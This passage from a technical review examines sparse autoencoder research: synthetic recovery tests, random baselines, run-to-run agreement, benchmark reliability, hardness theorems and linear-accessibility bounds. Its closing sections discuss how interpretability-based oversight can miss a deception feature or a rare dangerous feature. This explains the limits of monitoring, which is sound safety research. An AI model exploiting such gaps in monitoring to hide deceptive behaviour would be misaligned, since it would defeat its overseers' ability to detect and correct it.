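Because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers can only test recovery indirectly. For example, they can check how well an SAE reconstructs activations, how it scores on benchmarks, whether a second training run finds the same latents, and whether single latents behave as their labels suggest. Each test is informative only if SAEs with the wrong features tend to fail it.

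### Good reconstruction from wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested reconstruction on synthetic data. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, with an average of 20 active in each activation. Every SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. For each feature, they then found the atom with the highest cosine similarity (the inner product of two unit vectors).

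When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, three of the 3,200 features had an atom with a similarity above 0.8. With 32 atoms for every dimension, many combinations of 20 wrong atoms can approximate an activation. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a second test, the rarest features were active about three times in a million activations and the most common about 6% of the time. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features.

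Sparse inference is hard on Korznikov and colleagues' data. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests, an oracle began to succeed at about 2k ln(n/k) dimensions, which is about 200 for 20 active features out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues' data have only 100, so even FISTA with the true dictionary would probably get many codes wrong. The sparsest code is still unique, because a random dictionary in 100 dimensions almost certainly has a spark of 101, but finding it might take an exhaustive search. A language model may be an easier case. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. If it had 73,728 features, the same rule would require about 1,100 dimensions for 80 active features and 3,500 for 320.

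Hard inference can't be the whole explanation, though, since TopK learned nearly the entire dictionary from the same data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features in each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success is surprising because that number varied between activations in the data, and TopK, unlike BatchTopK, can't accommodate this variation.

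### Partly random SAEs

On language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs that can't learn freely still score well. They trained three restricted versions alongside each ordinary SAE:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial atoms, so only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can move its atoms, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
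- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that uses one or five latents, and RAVEL is the editing benchmark described earlier.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
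|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained SAE scored 0.90 on an automated interpretability test similar to the one O'Neill and colleagues used on GPT-2.

The results of Korznikov and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline in the table comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three runs of each SAE, the lack of a significant difference doesn't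 show that two SAEs are equally good.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its atoms reaching a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But an atom that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder is also unrestricted, so the latent can learn when the feature is active.

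Probing depends only on the codes, so the frozen encoder is a cleaner control for it. The frozen encoder scored 0.638, above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because some of its 73,728 random latents will track almost any concept by luck. Only the part of a 0.72 probing score above 0.64 should therefore count as evidence of learning. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

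They also found that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its atoms were still close to their random starting directions. By the end of training, it explained 86%. If the starting directions have a lasting influence, SAEs with different random starts should end up with different dictionaries.

### Agreement between runs

Suppose a model has one true dictionary. If two SAEs have both learned all of it, each latent in one must have a counterpart in the other. If a latent has no counterpart, either it doesn't represent a true feature or the other SAE has missed that feature.

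Agreement between two runs is much weaker evidence, because both can make the same mistake, such as feature absorption. They can also agree because they share a starting point. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, using different seeds but the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by atoms, and called a latent shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

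Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each of the other runs, only about 1% would have no counterpart. Some latents therefore recur reliably and others almost never do.

Some of the latents that don't recur are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A description of this latent scored 0.87 for predicting its activity, but its closest match in the other run was unrelated. A single run can therefore miss directions that people find meaningful.

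Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a higher k reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss, but it could also arise if several dictionaries fit the data equally well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this second explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average was about 75% of runs. This criterion is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents share a match. Most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

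The unstable latents, found in at most 5% of other runs, were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing unstable latents reduced explained variance much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents.

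The unstable atoms differed individually between runs, but as a group they occupied much the same lower-dimensional subspace each time. For example, one SAE might learn two atoms along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might learn the same pair rotated by 45°. Both pairs would span the same plane but have no direction in common. If the network has two separate features in that plane, at least one SAE is wrong. If the network instead uses the plane as a whole, with no preferred directions, neither pair is the true one and the assumption of a single true dictionary fails.

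### More data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs agree more when trained on more data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The table gives the share of latents on Gemma-2-2B that matched the reference.

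| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so it is a poor guide to whether the latents have stopped changing. Other benchmark scores often did not improve with more data.

The results don't show how closely two fully trained SAEs would agree, because only one was trained on 500 million tokens. The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Ghosh and colleagues state that the number of training steps was fixed and that each activation was used only once, but these can't both be true with their constant batch size of 2,048. Using each activation once would take about 2,400 steps for 5 million tokens and 244,000 for 500 million.

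The SAEs may also have had the same random initialization. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had been initialized independently. If they did share an initialization, some of the measured agreement may be due to that.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same dictionary as both amounts grow. The theorem assumes that all dictionaries with the lowest loss have the same atoms, possibly in a different order, and that training finds one of these dictionaries. These are the assumptions most in doubt for language models.

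### Which benchmarks track true features

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by Chanin (2026), examines SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks. Chanin built synthetic versions of three of its tests on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known:

- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) sets to zero the latents most important for recognizing one class, such as a profession. A good SAE should lose the ability to recognize that class but not the others.
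- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are male. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents most associated with gender are set to zero.

Chanin ranked 35 SAEs of five types by each score and used rank correlation to compare each ranking with the ranking by MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

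| Benchmark | Fewest latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature | 0.70 (1 latent) | 0.49 (16 latents) |
| Probing for a combination of features | 0.48 (1 latent) | 0.87 (16 latents) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | 0.60 (500 latents) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10 latents) | −0.64 (500 latents) |

Sparse probing was the most reliable, but it can't distinguish a good dictionary from an excellent one. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' classifiers did about as well on raw activations, so good classification doesn't require an SAE.

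SCR failed a more basic test because, with 10 latents (its standard setting), it scored 11 of the 35 SAEs above an oracle with true features and perfect codes. TPP was unrelated to MCC at the same setting. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when computed with 500 latents, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either score.

Random variation also makes similar SAEs hard to compare. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between versions. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Two single evaluations of one-latent probing must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably distinguished on SAEBench's original five datasets, compared with 0.004 on a newer version with 113 datasets. Korznikov and colleagues used the five-dataset version, so repeating their comparison on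 the larger one would give a clearer result.

Automated interpretability couldn't be tested against known features because it requires natural text, and RAVEL couldn't because it requires a real language model. These are also the two measures on which the soft-frozen SAE came closest to the trained one.

### Interventions on single latents

A benchmark average can hide latents that don't work. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested latents one by one, mostly in a toy model that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal matched each feature to the atom with the highest absolute similarity, then activated the feature alone 500 times to see whether the latent responded. Bal then intervened on the latent in two ways, by setting it to zero and by forcing it on.

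The abstract reports that up to 77% of the features that pass a similarity threshold of 0.90 are "causally inert", meaning that the matched latent never activates for them. This figure is misleading because it comes from 17 of the 22 features in a deliberately poor SAE, and only one of those 17 had a match above 0.90. In a more carefully controlled rerun, the latent never responded for 3 of the 18 features that passed the threshold in the poor SAE, and for 2 of 22 in a good one.

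All five of these failures occurred because the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions and the SAE had learned one atom for both. The ReLU lets the latent respond to only one of the two features, but a similarity score that ignores sign counts both as recovered. A similarity score that kept the sign would have exposed the error without any intervention.

Unlike similarity alone, the interventions showed that an atom can help change a model's behaviour even when its latent is no use for monitoring that behaviour. Setting the latent to zero had no effect on the feature it did not respond to, but forcing it to a negative value raised that feature's output with little effect on the others.

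Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts. The true directions were unknown, so Bal estimated each one as the difference between the average activations on eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching atom, and one of the seven latents never responded to its concept. The other 76 concepts may be missing from the dictionary, or the estimates from 16 prompts may be poor.

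### Controlling false discoveries

When a researcher searches thousands of latents for one related to a concept, some will look related by chance. If 512 latents were unrelated to sentiment, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 26 false discoveries. Enkhbayar (2025) addresses this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* with knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each latent with an artificial one.

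A knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but it contains no additional information about the label. Enkhbayar fits one classifier to the latents and their knockoffs together, and scores each latent by

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a latent that tells us nothing new about the label, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects latents with W above a threshold t, which it makes as low as possible while keeping

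(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

so that, on average, at most 10% of the selected latents are false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It selected 129 latents, or about 25%. The 10% guarantee requires knockoffs that match the distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which poorly fits activations that are never negative and often exactly zero, so the true false discovery rate could be above 10%.

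Enkhbayar interprets the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but they may represent true features that have nothing to do with sentiment. A selected latent may not match a true feature either, because a latent that mixes a feature for praise with one for film titles can still help predict sentiment and pass the test. Knockoffs also assess only latents the SAE already has, so they can't reveal a feature it failed to learn.

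## What worst-case hardness implies for a trained network

The hardness theorems might seem to prove that no SAE can find all of a network's features. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. No fast algorithm solves every instance of sparse inference or dictionary learning.
2. A trained network's activations are among the instances that fast algorithms can't solve.
3. The dictionary with the sparsest codes is the one that contains the network's features.
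4. A dictionary that is only close to the sparsest would not be good enough.

If P ≠ NP, the NP-hardness proofs establish the first premise. No theorem establishes the other three premises, which are claims about networks and about what researchers need.

### Whether activations are hard instances

NP-hardness describes how algorithms perform on an infinite family of problem instances of growing size, but the activations of one network are a single instance. For any single instance, there is a fast program that solves it, because a program could contain the answer and print it. Finding that program may be very difficult, but NP-hardness doesn't measure how difficult it is for one particular network.

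The data in the hardness proofs encode problems about set cover and friendship networks, and there is no obvious reason why training a language model would produce similar data. But activations don't closely resemble the random data on which fast algorithms are proven to work either, since a language model's features are correlated and differ greatly in frequency. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the second premise is true.

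Failed experiments are weak evidence that a problem is intractable. On some of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, three types of SAE recovered almost no features, while a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. Anyone who had tried only the first three might have concluded that recovering the features was intractable.

### Whether the sparsest dictionary is the right one

Feature absorption is a counterexample to the third premise, because the sparsest dictionary for dogs and labradors is not the true one. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes that much SAE work also assumes each atom has a single meaning that people can interpret in isolation. If this is wrong, even the true dictionary might not give a readable list of concepts.

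These objections weaken the argument from NP-hardness, but they don't strengthen the case for SAEs. If the sparsest dictionary is not the right one, the difficulty of finding it matters less, but a solver that always found it would also be less useful.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the dictionary is for. A researcher looking for new concepts doesn't need the best possible dictionary, and the known results on approximation allow much less error than SAEs usually leave. A safety guarantee does need a complete list of features, but closeness to the lowest loss is a poor measure of completeness. A dictionary with slightly more than the lowest loss could contain every feature, but it could also lack a rare one, because leaving out a feature that is active on one token in a million adds at most about a millionth of its typical squared strength to the average error.

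### What the network itself can read

The main reply to the argument is that the network's own computation is limited too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, after trying several classical dictionary learning methods. They chose SAEs because SAEs could handle very large datasets, and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself can't access. They point out that exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the network certainly isn't doing it. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as a layer of the network, so it should be about as good as that layer at reading features.

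Hard instances may not matter in a trained network. A feature affects the network's output only if later parts of the network depend on it, and those parts compute weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The features that the network uses should therefore be easy to read.

However, "easy to read" assumes that one already has the right weights. The network acquired its weights through long training to predict text, whereas an SAE learns its weights from the activations alone. Bricken and colleagues excluded the features' effects on the model's output from SAE training so that they could later use those effects to check the results. The reply therefore concerns sparse inference, but dictionary learning could still be hard.

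O'Neill and colleagues call the restriction to a weak encoder "overly restrictive", because many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation build a language model's representations. This doesn't fully answer Bricken and colleagues, because each neuron that reads a feature does so in one step, even if many layers help to write that feature into the activations. A stronger objection is that several later layers could read the feature together. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative decoding similar to LISTA. A language model could therefore store features too densely for a one-pass encoder to read, though the proof doesn't show that trained transformers carry out such decoding.

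A network may also use features without reading each one accurately. A layer with a few thousand neurons can't give each of a million features its own neuron. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, take this as a sign that layers do more than extract individual features. Shi and colleagues also distinguish between a layer using a feature and accurately recovering its value.

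NP-hardness is not a good reason to prefer a weak encoder to ISTA or OMP, because those methods don't solve the exact problem either. They run in polynomial time, and a deep enough network could imitate their steps. A strong method might still find features that the network never uses, but researchers can test for this by changing a feature and checking whether the network's output changes.

Another way to avoid the problem would be to train a network without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing activations to be sparse, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds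 to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text can therefore favour neurons that mix features even without superposition.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues work out how densely a network can pack its features and still read them in one step. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, x = Dz. Linear accessibility also requires each feature to have a probe, a vector whose inner product with x is within ε of the feature's strength. The probes must work for every code with at most k active features and strengths between −1 and 1.

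A probe doesn't have to point in the same direction as its atom. For the atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) read both features perfectly, because each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's atom. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which all the atoms are nearly parallel and each probe is nearly orthogonal to its own atom, but the probes still read every feature accurately. High coherence alone therefore doesn't rule out linear accessibility, and an SAE's encoder weights can reasonably differ from its atoms.

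For n features in m dimensions, L1 minimization can recover every code with k active features if m is about

k log(n/k)

Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least about

(k² / log k) · log(n/k)

and that about k² log n is enough. These expressions ignore constant factors and treat ε as fixed. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Linear reading mainly limits how many features can be active at once.

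The proof that k² log n is enough uses random atoms. With that many dimensions, the coherence is below ε/k, so k active features add less than ε to any reading. The lower bound extends the rank argument about SAE encoders:

1. Put the inner products of all the probes with all the atoms into a matrix. Its rank is at most m.
2. A matrix of low rank with diagonal entries near 1 must have a large entry somewhere off the diagonal. The same is true for any sufficiently large subset of the features.
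3. Large entries must therefore be common, and some probe overlaps at least 2k other atoms by more than ε/k.
4. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign. Activating those k features together changes the reading by more than ε, although the probe's own feature is off.

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to features that are either on or off, which the probe only has to detect with a threshold. The bound still holds with a bias and an increasing activation function, so it also applies to an ordinary SAE encoder.

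### A million features with 100 active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply the two formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. The formula for nonlinear decoding gives 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions. The formula for linear decoding gives (10,000 / ln 100) × ln(10,000), or about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for nonlinear decoding but far too few for linear decoding.

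Both figures are calculated with the constants set to 1, which neither theorem justifies. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, the oracle began to succeed at about twice the number of dimensions given by the first formula. Here that would be 1,840 dimensions, which would still fit. The constant for linear decoding is unknown and depends on the permitted error.

The example also lies outside the range in which Garg and colleagues prove their lower bound. Their theorem requires

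ε > k^1.5 · √5 / √n

which is about 2.2 for this example. Strengths are at most 1, so a probe that always returned 0 would have a smaller error than that. With a more useful ε of 0.5, the theorem covers at most 36 active features out of a million. Shi and colleagues state the bound even more narrowly, for an ε below 0.5 and a k that grows no faster than log n. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14.

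Garg and colleagues state the version for on-off features for any k below √n, which would include k = 100. But the proof uses a lemma that requires n > k²(4k + 1), or about 4 million features for k = 100. With a million features, the proof covers up to 62 active features. Probes that can handle 100 active features can also handle 62, so the bound for 62 still applies. With the constant set to 1, that bound is about 9,000 dimensions instead of 20,000.

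A simpler calculation, with no unknown constants, confirms that 4,096 dimensions are too few to detect every combination of 100 on-off features with thresholds. If each latent's weights are scaled so that its own feature contributes 1 to its input, any 100 other features must contribute less than 1 in total, or they would turn the latent on by themselves. Fewer than 100 features can therefore contribute more than 0.01 each. Negative contributions have nearly the same limit, because they must not turn the latent off when its own feature is on. The root-mean-square contribution of the other features can thus be at most about 0.010, but the Welch bound requires it to be at least 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, even if encoder and decoder weights differ. Meeting both limits takes at least about 9,500 dimensions.

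So Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion about linear decoding is right for the worst case, although their figure of 20,000 isn't a proven minimum.

### Typical combinations of features

A worst-case guarantee has to cover even the 100 features that interfere most with a particular probe, and those features may never occur together. Vompa instead fixes one set of active features and draws the atoms at random. Without noise, every reading is within ε of the true strength with probability at least 1 − δ if

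m ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

The required number of dimensions now grows in proportion to k instead of roughly k². For a million features with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. This is still well above 4,096, partly because all million readings must be accurate at once.

The requirements are much weaker if a few errors are acceptable. In a random dictionary of one million features in 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features of strength 1 typically add interference of about 0.16 to each inner product. An encoder that took inner products with the true atoms and applied a threshold of 0.7 would, on average, miss about three of the 100 active features and activate about four of the 999,900 inactive ones. The encoder can therefore do well on most combinations of features even if it fails badly on some.

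Real features are not random directions, and their correlations can make them easier or harder to recognize. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Each feature then strengthens the reading of the other. In an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July", the network has to recognize Christmas from its own direction alone.

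If a network reads its features in one step and tolerates occasional errors, an SAE's one-pass encoder with the right weights can read them about as well. If the network uses several layers to read more densely packed features, an SAE may miss features that affect the network's behaviour. It is unclear which case describes trained language models. In either case, the SAE still has to learn the right weights.

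### Certifying that a list is complete

Even if an SAE found every feature, a researcher could not be sure of it, because there is no known efficient, general method for certifying that a learned dictionary is optimal or complete.

One can easily verify a dictionary's own score by multiplying the dictionary by the codes, comparing the result with the activations and counting the nonzero entries. Proving that the dictionary is optimal also requires showing that no other dictionary scores better. A convex solver can certify that a code minimizes the L1 objective for a given dictionary, but this is no evidence that the dictionary is right. The restricted isometry property (RIP) would give stronger guarantees about the codes, but checking it is also NP-hard in general.

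Tillmann points out that even a simpler question is not known to belong to NP. The question is whether a dictionary of a given size can reproduce some activations with at most a given total number of nonzero coefficients. It would belong to NP if every "yes" had a short proof that a computer could check quickly. The obvious proof is the dictionary and the codes, but writing down their exact entries might take too many digits.

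Even proof that a dictionary has the lowest possible loss would not show that it is complete, because the lowest-loss dictionary can be wrong. Bricken and colleagues long searched for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does for most machine learning models, but found nothing satisfactory.

The available tests can show that a dictionary is incomplete by finding one feature that the network uses and the dictionary lacks, but they can't prove that a dictionary is complete. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" requirement for SAEs in high-stakes uses such as oversight. Identifiability guarantees that separate training runs find nearly the same dictionary and codes, but every run could still miss the same feature.

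This matters most for enumerative safety, which needs the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for. Bricken and colleagues see no way to search or enumerate the space of a network's internal states without first splitting it into independent components that people can understand separately. A list of features can't rule out dangerous behaviour if nobody can show that the list is complete. If an SAE finds a deception feature that affects the network's behaviour as expected, that is good evidence that such a feature exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists.

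### Features too rare to learn

Even with unlimited computing power, a lack of data would prevent a complete list of features. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations, one per token. A feature that is active on one token in a billion would appear about eight times. A feature ten times rarer would have about a 45% chance of never appearing.

Eight examples may not be enough either. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' test with 100 features, classical dictionary learning failed when each feature appeared about ten times but succeeded at about 100. If a feature active once in a billion tokens also needed 100 appearances, training would require 100 billion tokens, the size of the dataset Bricken and colleagues used to train the language model itself.

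Rare features also have little effect on the loss, so an SAE with a limited number of latents lowers the loss more by representing a common feature, or even by splitting it into several latents.

Researchers could add texts that are likely to activate a rare feature, but they would need to know what to look for, which a complete list of features was supposed to make unnecessary.

The same limit applies to monitoring. Suppose a perfect detector for some dangerous feature found no occurrences in 8 billion randomly chosen tokens. A researcher could conclude with 95% confidence only that the feature is active on fewer than about one token in 2.7 billion. Over another trillion tokens of the same kind, the feature could still be active about 375 times.
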